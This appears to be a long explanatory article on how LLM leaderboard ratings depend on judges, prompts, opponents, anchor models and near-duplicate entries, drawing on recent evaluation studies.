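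Lushtaku and colleagues compared four judging methods in this test, all using the same language model, Gemma 4 31B. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard methods produced only a winner and a loser. The researchers ran JudgeArena's own method once with probabilities and once with its scores reduced to wins and losses, and using probabilities significantly lowered the error. The choice of model also matters. In a separate test of agreement with voters, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash both scored 0.17 with JudgeArena's instruction, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.11. Gemini's score was almost the same with the Arena-Hard instruction, at 0.16.

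*RankJudge* (2026), which rates LLM judges against one another on multi-turn conversations, puts Gemma 264 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a more capable judge may catch errors that voters miss, which would move its ratings further from theirs. Distance from human ratings measures how well a judge imitates voters, so an evaluator who wants to know which answers are correct needs a different test.

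### A stretched scale

Kargi and Salinas found that their judges exaggerated the gaps between models when the ratings counted only wins, ties and losses. The weakest quarter of models came out 61 points too low on average, and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. If voters prefer A to B in 65% of battles, for example, A leads by 108 points. A judge with one consistent taste might prefer A in 75%, which would make the lead 191 points. Both would put A first, but the judge's rating would overstate how often people prefer it.

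To correct this, Kargi and Salinas used the size of the score difference, as JudgeArena does. They chose the factor in the formula separately for each judge, rather than fixing it at 0.3, so that the resulting probabilities matched human votes as closely as possible. They left out all votes on the model they were about to rate. For one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, the factor was 0.36, so a lead of one point counted as a 59% chance of winning. Across the eight judges, the average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, and the order of the models hardly changed. The new error is much lower than JudgeArena's 54, but Kargi and Salinas also had over four times as many battles per model.

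They attribute the improvement to the information in the score differences, but one of their checks weakens this explanation. When they ignored the size of the differences and counted every win as 0.75 of a win, the average error was 17.5 points, slightly lower than when they used the scores. They picked 0.75 with hindsight, which gave it an advantage. Even so, most of the gain seems to come from treating the judge's wins as less than certain. The correction also went slightly too far, placing the strongest quarter of models 24 points too low on average.

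The method works less well when a judge's scores carry little information. On a French voting site, it worsened the model rankings for two Qwen judges. One of them, Qwen3-32B, reversed its preference in 47% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

### Intervals that allow for the judge's error

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the judge's systematic errors, and collecting more battles doesn't remove them. Kargi and Salinas widen the interval using split conformal prediction, which estimates how wrong the next rating may be from the errors on models that already have human ratings.

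They start with a group of 27 such models. For each one, they calculate the difference between its judge-based and human ratings and divide it by the standard error, a measure of the noise from the sample of battles. They then sort the 27 ratios from smallest to largest and, for a 90% interval, take the 26th. The interval for a new model is:

judge-based rating ± 26th ratio × standard error

If that ratio is 3 and a new model has a rating of 1450 with a standard error of 12, the interval is 1450 ± 36. An ordinary 90% interval would be about 1450 ± 20. The wider interval is meant to contain the rating that human voters would give the model, even though nobody has voted on it.

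In tests on the other 28 models, with score differences converted to probabilities, the intervals contained the human rating in 92–96% of cases, depending on the judge. Their typical total width was 74 to 143 Elo points. With plain wins and losses, coverage was also close to 90%, but the intervals were 132 to 261 points wide. Even the narrower intervals are wider than many of the leaderboard gaps that people discuss.

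The 90% guarantee holds only if the new model resembles those used to calculate the ratio. When Kargi and Salinas used the ratio from one Arena dataset on a newer one, coverage fell to 71%, and on the French site it fell to 82%. Recalculating the ratio from human ratings in the new setting brought coverage back to about 94%, so the method still needs some human votes. The method did better with new models on the same site, where intervals using a ratio calculated only from earlier models covered 93% of later ones. The guarantee is also an average over all models, so coverage could be lower for some groups, such as the strongest models.

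### The judge's instructions

Small changes to a judge's instruction can affect its scores even when the meaning stays the same. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues gave seven judges an instruction and three altered versions of it, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They used item response theory to estimate the quality of each text separately from the effect of the instruction.

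The researchers measured consistency by examining how much quality varied among texts that received the same score. Under one version, for example, a judge might give 4 out of 5 only to texts of similar quality, but under another it might give that score to texts of widely varying quality. They calculated how much this spread differed between versions, relative to its average, and accepted values below 0.10. No judge met this standard on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a value of 0.06 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.60. Judges of images were much more sensitive to the version used, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had values of 1.0 or more on every image task. A high value is a warning, but it does not estimate the rating error or show how many places a model would move in a ranking.

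More detailed instructions often made judges more consistent. GPT-4o's value for judging how natural a conversation sounded fell from 0.28 to 0.10 when the instruction described the criterion more fully, and to 0.01 when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the same request made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria that Choi and colleagues tested, so an instruction that suits one judge may not suit another.

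The scoring range also affects the ratings. When Kargi and Salinas asked Qwen3-32B for marks from 1 to 10, ratings based on the resulting wins, ties and losses had an average error of 31 points. With marks from 0 to 1, the error was 59 points. Converting the marks to probabilities instead, with a factor fitted separately for each range, reduced the errors to 22 and 19 points and removed much of the effect of the range.

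PRIMEAPE tested larger changes to the wording and format of the instructions, and ranked the twelve judges by how well they agreed with people. Each of the three instructions produced 35 rankings, one for each combination of seven languages and five criteria. The same judge came first under all three instructions in only four of the 35 cases. The average correlation between rankings was 0.59 (Kendall's tau), which means that about 80% of pairs of judges kept their order when the instruction changed. Without the three weakest judges, which were nearly always at the bottom, about 74% of pairs did.

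These rankings compare judges, not the models whose answers they judged, so they do not show that model ratings would change as much. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, since the Spanish data had only 86 comparisons. Averages over the five criteria were steadier. In every language, the same judge ranked first under the instruction that Mikhailov and colleagues selected for their later tests and under the instruction with the best average result.

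Asking a judge to explain its verdicts was not a reliable safeguard against disagreement with people. Explanations slightly raised average agreement when the judge assessed all criteria together, but lowered it when the judge assessed each criterion in a separate request. The explanations clearly supported the verdicts whether or not people agreed with them. When the judge and people disagreed, readers could still identify the judge's verdict from its explanation alone in 87% of cases.

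### When the judge defines a mistake

An LLM judge can also decide what counts as an event in an evaluation. One has done so in Arena's score for agents' command-line mistakes since Arena revised the score on 12 October 2026. Arena says its agent leaderboard combines users' approval and corrections with signals from the computer, such as the exit code a command returns to report success or failure.

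The old rules wrongly flagged some commands as failures, because a search can return a failure code when it finds nothing and a test program can return one when it correctly detects a fault. The rules also missed errors in chains of commands, where a later success can hide an earlier failure. The new judge assesses what each command was for, what happened, what caused any error and whether the agent fixed it within the same command. Suppose the old rules flag ten of an agent's 100 commands, and eight of those are tests that worked as intended. The agent's failure rate is 10% under the old rules and 2% under the new definition, although its behaviour is the same.

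Arena also switched from recovery time to failures per command on the same day, so the shifts in the ranking can't be attributed to the judge alone. The old formula ignored sessions without a failure. Suppose one agent fails twice in 100 commands and takes three turns to recover each time, while another fails 20 times and always recovers in one turn. The second agent ranks higher under the old formula but lower under the new one, even if both formulas use the same list of failures.

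The new score is closer to what most people would mean by reliable use of the command line, and Arena renamed it from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability" (Bash is a common command-line program). Evaluators could separately check whether the judge identifies failures more accurately than the rules did by comparing both against a sample of commands labelled by programmers. To separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new formula, they could score the same sessions with the new judge and the old formula, then with the old rules and the new formula.

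## How far does a rating depend on the prompts?

A model's rating would depend on the prompts even if the judges were perfect. The mix of prompts determines how much each kind of task counts, so a model that programs well rates higher when many users ask for code. The wording also matters, because a model may solve a problem when it is phrased one way and fail when it is phrased another.

### A rating as an average over tasks

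Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of coding prompts but on only 40% of writing prompts. If c is the share of coding prompts and all the rest are writing prompts, A's overall win rate is:

c × 70% + (1 − c) × 40%

With equal numbers of coding and other prompts, A wins 55% of battles and leads by 35 Elo points. If only a fifth of the prompts are about coding, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points. A falls behind when less than a third of the prompts are about coding, although neither model has changed.

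Anyone who knows the win rates by task can reweight them to match their own mix of prompts. A publisher whose prompts are 90% writing would expect A to win 43% of battles. The overall rating isn't enough for this calculation, because it contains only the average.

### The prompts on Arena

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries in the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of the prompts on Arena, so skill at SQL hardly affects a model's overall rating. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Scale Showdown, another service that compares models side by side. It found that users' professions shaped both their requests and the models they preferred. People in science and engineering mainly wanted help solving problems, while lawyers relied heavily on models for drafting.

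Each of Arena's category leaderboards ranks models using only the votes on prompts in that category. The "Hard" category covers about a third of all prompts, far more than the Expert category. LMArena launched eight occupational leaderboards, from software to medicine, at the same time as the Expert one. According to its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, one aim was to distinguish "generalist" models from "specialists".

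These leaderboards depend on how Arena sorts the prompts. In October 2025 Arena removed prompts from its Coding category that only looked like code, such as text with Markdown formatting, and applied the new rule to old votes. Arena's descriptions of its Expert category differ. According to the help page, the prompts come from "expert contributors", but according to the changelog, Arena identifies them by their depth of reasoning and specificity. Under the changelog's criteria, a difficult question from anyone would qualify.

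### What changes on expert prompts

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the ratings of 139 models on general and expert prompts, using data from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning was rated 1460 on general prompts and 1545 on expert ones, while Grok 4.1 was rated 1465 and 1440. Grok therefore led by five points on general prompts but trailed by 105 on expert ones, which raises Opus's expected score against it from 49% to 65%.

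The typical shift was smaller. The median "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, gained 15 points on expert prompts, and the median model among the others lost 9. Each leaderboard's zero point is set by convention, so the gain of 15 means little by itself, but the 24-point difference between the two groups is meaningful.

The sharper separation between models on the Expert leaderboard may be partly due to its different voters, not just its harder prompts. LMArena itself credits it to experts' higher standards. To distinguish the two effects, the same people would have to judge answers to both kinds of prompt.

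### Specialists and generalists

Prompts often belong to several categories at once, and a separate leaderboard for each category can't show what happens when they combine. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, instead let a model's rating vary with the ten category tags that Arena attaches to prompts:

rating on a prompt = base rating + adjustment for each of the prompt's tags

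Each model has its own adjustments, and its adjusted rating then goes into the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers also calculated a range of plausible ranks for each model from the confidence intervals for how far it was ahead of or behind each of the others.

They applied this to ten models in a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 battles. Grok-4 ranked last for a combination of tags typical of complex coding and first for a creative combination, and in each case its range contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second for the coding combination and ninth for the creative one.

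Such clear results were rare. The researchers also ranked the ten models separately for each of the ten tags, which gave 100 ranges of plausible ranks. Only six of these covered three ranks or fewer. For creative writing, ChatGPT-4o's estimated rank was fourth, but its range ran from first to seventh. Some models' estimated ranks were still fairly stable across tags. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the top five for all ten tags, and Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro were never above seventh.

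The method assumes that the effects of tags add up. Grok-4 ranked fifth for the coding tag alone and fell to last only when the formula added the adjustments for problem solving, real-world tasks and other tags. The formula will underrate a model that handles a combination of tags better than the individual tags suggest. The tags can also be odd. One prompt asked for five catchy brand names combining Lego and résumé building, and its tags were domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy, but not creativity.

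Avelar Menendez and colleagues also tested prompt length, using five older models. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts of up to about 240 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, there was too little evidence to rule out any of the five ranks for any model, so the models may still differ in how well they handle long prompts.

### Does one ranking hide many?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena's single ranking merges groups of voters with conflicting preferences. They used the same public dataset, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted one global Bradley–Terry ranking to all of these votes and 388 others to groups of at least 50 votes. The votes in each group shared a language, a language family, a task, or a combination of these.

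The global ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only about 11% of votes. Rankings for single languages placed the models much further apart and gave the winners higher probabilities. In the rankings for language families, the global top five were on average 5 to 14 places away from their global ranks. Grok-4, third overall, was last of the 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic. Rankings by task alone or by the hour of the vote looked much like the global one. The evidence for conflicting groups therefore comes mostly from differences between languages.

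Small samples could have produced much of this pattern. In a group of 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears in about two battles on average, and a model that happens to win both gets an extremely high rating. Moondra and colleagues also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so ratings that were extreme by chance would still have scored well. Random groups of votes gave less extreme ratings, but this is evidence against the small-sample explanation only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

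The researchers also report that 72% of decisive votes "cancel", meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models. If one model wins 64 of 100 battles, its opponent's 36 votes cancel 36 of the winner's, so 72 votes cancel in total. A figure of 72% would therefore be expected if the more popular model in each pair won about 64% of the time, even with no opposing groups of voters. Moondra and colleagues also describe Arena's top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable because a 50-point gap gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning. On the standard Elo scale the chance is 57%, and with enough votes an evaluator can be confident of even a small lead.

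An alternative to a single global ranking is a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65%. A simple algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and repeats this until it reaches a target. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold.

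That result is less impressive than it looks, because five random rankings could together cover about 97% of votes. A ranking that places the models in random order, with very large gaps between them, would confidently pick the winner about half the time. Five unrelated rankings of this kind would all be wrong on only one vote in 32. With the threshold at 65%, the algorithm's five choices came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge. These look more like small groups with extreme ratings than the main divisions among Arena's voters.

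Models may well differ in their ability to handle each language, and several rankings could still serve users better than one. A fairer test would use only languages with many votes and check each ranking on votes that were not used to fit it.

### Ratings for a single prompt

A leaderboard for one category of prompts needs many votes in that category. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get them. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, can estimate ratings even for a prompt that nobody has voted on.

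"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" starts with an ordinary language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a rating for each of 130 models. It trains this model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, adjusting it so that its ratings for each prompt make the actual vote more probable. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but each model's rating now depends on the prompt.

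A company can also rate models for its own mix of work by supplying a sample of past prompts. The method predicts each pair's win rate on every prompt, averages these win rates, and fits ordinary ratings to the averages. Averaging the ratings would give a different result. If model A leads model B by 400 points on one prompt and trails by 200 on another, its average lead is 100 points, which implies a 64% win rate. But its predicted win rates on the two prompts are 91% and 24%, which average 57% and correspond to a lead of 52 points. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, samples of 100 to 250 gave ratings close to those from a full category leaderboard.

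Unlike Moondra and colleagues, Frick and colleagues tested their ratings on 41,507 votes left out of training. An overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and the prompt-specific ratings improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. Knowing the prompt therefore helps a good deal in predicting which model will win.

In January 2025 the researchers also entered a "router" on Arena, which passed each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted rating for it. The best version scored 1389, 25 points above the best single model, so it would win about 54% of battles against that model. The router's score in its worst category was 51 points higher than that model's score in its own worst category. The modest overall gain suggests that the top model was already a good choice for many prompts, although a more accurate router might have gained more.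 The predicted ratings also reflected more than voters' tastes. On LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, a router using the largest version of the prediction model scored higher than any single model in its pool.

The method assumes that votes on each prompt follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the training votes include similar prompts. For an unusual request, the ratings come mostly from votes on more common requests that resemble it. A new model has no rating until it has received votes and the researchers have retrained the system.

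### Sharing votes between tasks

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, address the same shortage of votes without training a language model. They arrange the ratings in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and assume that a few hidden skills explain most of it. With three skills, the rating of model m on task t is:

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Each s is the model's level in one skill, and each w is how much the task depends on that skill. For 30 models and ten tasks, separate leaderboards require 300 ratings, but this method needs only 120 numbers, three for each model and three for each task. Votes on mathematics can help estimate ratings for coding if both tasks draw on the same skills.

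The researchers tested this on 81,150 Arena votes, treating separate Bradley–Terry fits to all the data as correct. They fitted both methods to smaller samples and measured what share of each task's top five each method got wrong.

| Votes in the sample, all ten tasks | Shared skills | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 58% | 65% |
| 8,115 | 36% | 43% |
| 16,230 | 29% | 33% |
| 40,575 | 22% | 20% |

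Sharing votes across tasks helped when votes were scarce, but did slightly worse than not sharing them when half the data was available. Neither method was accurate with few votes. Even with about 4,000 votes per task, each method got about one of the top five models wrong, so small differences near the top of a category leaderboard deserve caution.

The test favoured Li and colleagues' method because they chose three skills after looking at the full data. It also favoured the alternative, separate fits, as the samples grew, because separate fits defined the correct answer. Li and colleagues' method fills gaps by assuming that tasks have skills in common, so it works less well if success at a task depends on a skill that few other tasks require. Its guarantees also require that no task or pair of models is much rarer than the others, which may not be true on a site where new models keep replacing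 old ones.

Three hidden skills accounted for over 94% of the variation in the full table, so the models' strengths on different tasks were far from independent. This gives some support to overall ratings.

### The same problem in different words

Wording is a particular concern for scored tests because they usually have one fixed wording for each question, whereas Arena's users phrase similar requests in many ways. By 2024, researchers had shown that rephrasing or reformatting questions could change models' scores. More recent studies also examine whether it changes how the models rank.

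*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models scored lower on paraphrased questions but largely kept their rankings. No single paraphrase consistently helped or hurt. The models may have scored lower because they had seen the original questions during training.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with published weights on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. A language model wrote about 20 versions of each question, for example by adding a persona, changing the tone or reordering the information. A second model discarded versions whose correct answer had changed. In one case, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, but its answer was that information was missing when the same problem was written as a series of questions.

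The researchers report three scores for each model: its accuracy on the original wording, the share of questions it got right in every version, and the share it got right in at least one. The table gives these for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Original wording | Every version | At least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.2% (1) | 23.4% (1) | 97.0% (1) |
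| Phi-4 | 80.6% (2) | 21.4% (2) | 95.6% (2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% (3) | 21.0% (3) | 95.4% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% (4) | 15.2% (5) | 94.8% (5) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 64.4% (5) | 13.6% (7) | 95.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% (6) | 16.4% (4) | 92.6% (6) |
| Mistral-7B | 54.8% (7) | 14.2% (6) | 92.4% (7) |
| Granite-34B-Code | 46.4% (8) | 5.8% (8) | 89.6% (8) |

The scores varied widely, but no model moved more than two places on any of the three benchmarks, and some of those moves were within the margin of error. Thakur and colleagues also found that largely the same kinds of rewording caused the biggest drops in correct answers across models, and a change that lowers every model's score has little effect on their order.

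The extreme scores also exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording but got only 38.2% of questions right in all 21 versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 21 right 34% of the time. Some errors may also come from faulty rewordings, since language models checked them and the researchers did not compare those checks with human judgement. When they used other models to write and check the versions and mark the answers, the average loss from rewording fell from 46 points to as little as 34.

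Rankings are less stable when models receive different prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. These models often take an instruction along with the text. When all the models used default instructions, bge-large ranked fifth. It rose to third when it used its best instruction and the others kept their defaults.

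Thakur and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 are less sensitive to wording. They conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because these lose more points than they gain when the wording changes. But a model that already gets 95% of questions right has little room to gain. On GSM8K, the stronger models were steadier on the questions they had originally got right. GPT-OSS-20B answered every version correctly for 40% of the questions it had originally got right, compared with only 6% for Mistral-7B.

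## How far does a rating depend on the opponents?

If the Bradley–Terry model described votes exactly, a model's opponents, whether strong or weak, human or AI, would affect only the precision of its rating. For example, if A leads B by 100 Elo points and B leads C by 100, an evaluator with only A–B and B–C votes would find the same 200-point gap between A and C as one with only A–C votes, apart from sampling noise.

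The noise in the ratings does depend on which models meet. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the fitted strengths approach the true ones under a wide range of schedules. Their upper bound on the error for a pair of models depends partly on the electrical resistance between the two, treating each pair that has met as joined by a wire that conducts better the more votes the pair has. The error grows with this resistance. For two equally strong models with 100 direct votes, the standard error of the gap is about 35 Elo points. If they have never met, but each has 100 votes against a third model of the same strength, the resistance doubles and the standard error rises to 49 points.

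### When the results don't add up

Converting each win rate into an Elo lead gives a simple test of the Bradley–Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry fits exactly only if the leads around every loop of AI models add up to zero. In the example above, A leads B by 100, B leads C by 100 and C trails A by 200, so the leads add up to 100 + 100 − 200 = 0.

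The test fails badly when transitivity fails, that is, when A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but A doesn't tend to beat C. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, as in noisy rock-paper-scissors. An 80% win rate is a lead of 241 points, so the leads around the loop add up to 723.

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If every pair plays the same number of matches, each model wins half of its matches and all three get the same rating. If A and B instead play 90 matches and the other two pairs play 10 each, A wins 74 of its 100 matches, B wins 26 of its 100, and C wins 10 of its 20. The fitted ratings then put A about 192 points above B and 96 above C, which gives A a 63% chance of beating C, although C beats A 80% of the time.

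If B and C had played the 90 matches, B would have come first, and if C and A had played them, C would have come first, so the winner here depends only on the schedule. Playing a hundred times as many matches in the same proportions would narrow the confidence intervals but not change the ratings. Arena's schedule is also uneven, partly because the site retires old models.

The fit can put two models in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. In an example from Xing, converted here to Elo points, A leads both B and C by 20 points, while B leads C by 100. Every head-to-head result is consistent with the order A, B, C. But with 100 matches per pair, A wins about 106 of its 200 matches and B about 111, because B beats C more heavily than A does. The fit then puts B about 13 points above A. Xing attributes such patterns to voters' limited attention. Voters may easily notice what makes B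 better than C but miss a subtler and more important difference between A and C.

Evaluators can remove the effect of the schedule by giving every pair equal weight, however often its two models were compared. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines such a score, which still has a clear meaning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. It would rate the three models in the cycle as equal under any schedule, but it would still put B above A in Xing's example, where the pairs already had equal weight.

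### How transitive are LLM judges?

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) checked two judges' verdicts on AlpacaEval prompts for cycles, in which a judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. On single prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were non-transitive in 4% of cases when the models differed clearly in strength and in 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had non-transitive preferences in 21–23% of cases, regardless of how close the models were in strength. Position bias caused part of the non-transitivity, but GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles on prompts where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference.

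When the researchers averaged over prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo judging each pair of answers in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. Smaller departures from the formula remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models under test, won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

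Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models in turn as AlpacaEval's fixed baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of the ranks on average. Sampling noise would produce some of this disagreement even with a perfectly transitive judge.

They also ran a round-robin tournament, in which every model met every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. With both methods corrected for answer length, the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking was 95.0% for the fixed baseline and 96.4% for the round robin. Kendall's tau, a second measure of agreement, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, that means the round robin put about 13 of the 190 pairs in a different order from Arena's, compared with 17 for the fixed baseline. The round robin also used ten times as many comparisons, which may account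 for some of the gain. Without the length correction, the fixed baseline's rank correlation was only 81.4%, so the correction made much more difference than the switch to a round robin.

A full round robin needs many more comparisons as a leaderboard grows. Xu and colleagues designed a tournament that needs fewer, because it picks opponents close to a new model's current rating. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a newcomer needs about five opponents instead of 19. The rankings were nearly as good as those from a full round robin.

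In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could explain such inconsistencies. They had seven language models choose between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities (which is larger?) and radioactive isotopes (which has the longer half-life?). Their test covered every statistical model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise, including Bradley–Terry. These models all imply, for example, that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70%, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The choices broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of language model and task. They still did so when the researchers kept the prompt wording and option order fixed.

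Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model mixes several consistent orderings, as a crowd of voters can. If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, although every voter is consistent. The number of orderings that Chawla and colleagues inferred varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, the judge in several of the JudgeArena tests, they inferred about three for jokes but only one for each of the other tasks.

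This experiment did not compare answers from competing AI models, so its results do not show that leaderboards contain cycles. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that averaging over many prompts removes most cycles, even when a judge is inconsistent on individual prompts. Xing found a cyclic pattern in human votes on Chatbot Arena that was larger than sampling noise. This is evidence that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly, but it doesn't establish that any leading AI model has the wrong rank.

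### Choosing an anchor model

Comparing every pair of models requires 231 pairings for 22 models and 4,950 for 100, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single anchor model instead. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of anchor matters. Five LLM judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, giving 866,250 verdicts. For each judge, the researchers fitted a ranking to all the comparisons, then used only the comparisons with one model at a time to see how well that model would have served as the anchor.

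With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. The ranking it produced had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.818 and about 21 pairs in a different order. Very weak anchors also did badly. The best anchors were also in the middle of the ranking with the other judges and with the AlpacaEval prompts.

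Very strong anchors are of little use for comparing other models because they beat nearly all of them. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 other models, so on those prompts the others could be separated only by how heavily they lost. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any anchor.

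This loss of information can occur even when transitivity holds. Suppose two models are 50 Elo points apart. Against an anchor halfway between them, they win about 54% and 46% of comparisons. Against an anchor 400 points stronger than that one, they win about 10% and 8%. An evaluator would need roughly three times as many prompts to detect the difference with the stronger anchor, even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right.

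The shortage of informative prompts matters most when two models are close in quality. If one model does better than the other on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard one-sided test. Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, and Arena-Hard has fewer than either. If the model does better on 60%, the totals fall to 251 with the best anchor and 341 with o3.

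Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Changing the anchor moved the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18 when every pair was compared. However, they tried 22 anchors and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation averaged 0.480 across single anchors, only slightly below the 0.495 from comparing every pair.

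They recommend comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer. To compare one model with all the others, such as a model trained with a new method, they would use that model as the anchor and draw no conclusions about the other pairs. For a full leaderboard, they recommend choosing an anchor from the middle of the range, after a trial on a few prompts. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. The middle shifts as stronger models join the leaderboard, so a good anchor becomes a poor anchor over time.

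### Near-copies in the pool

Developers release models in different sizes and versions, so a pool often contains models that behave alike. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, adding a copy of a model would leave the expected ratings of all the others unchanged. But when models beat one another in a cycle, adding a copy can change the ranking. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example, and the three models from the earlier cycle can also illustrate this.

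Suppose that a copy of C joins A, B and C, and all pairs meet equally often. The two copies of C split their matches evenly. B usually beats both copies, and A usually loses to both. B therefore wins 60% of its matches overall and A wins 40%, so the fitted rating for B is about 106 points above A's, even though A still beats B 80% of the time.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that results between related models were more lopsided than their ratings implied. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. These percentages correspond to Elo leads of 105 and 73 points.

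When two models were related, the higher-rated one won more often than the same rating gap would imply between unrelated models. A 100-point gap between two versions of the same model behaved like an estimated 137-point gap between unrelated models, a factor of 1.37. The factor was 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. When ties counted as half a win, as they do on Arena, the factors fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Newer votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but the estimates were less precise.

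Bakshi and colleagues think this happens because related models answer in mostly similar ways, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. Unrelated models also differ in matters of taste, which makes the votes between them harder to predict. A strong model may therefore gain slightly from having weaker related models in the pool. On Arena, correcting for this effect barely changed the ranking.

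Entering a copy of a model can also help a developer through luck, because each entry has its own sampling error and the developer can advertise the higher score. This can happen even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In simulations based on Arena's scores, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) compared the better rank of a model and its clone with the average rank of the model entered alone. On the Expert, Multiturn and Coding leaderboards, some models gained around eight places on average, partly because many rivals had nearly the same score. The gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard and mostly disappeared for the very best and worst models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that leaderboards that rely on Bradley–Terry can be manipulated even if they are designed impartially.

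### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy is Nash averaging, which uses game theory to decide how much each opponent counts. Two imaginary players each choose a team, which is a weighted mix of models, and each player's score is their team's average lead over the other. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing teams, so no model beats the equilibrium team on average. If several teams qualify, Nash averaging uses the one with the most evenly spread weights. Each model's rating is its average lead over that team.

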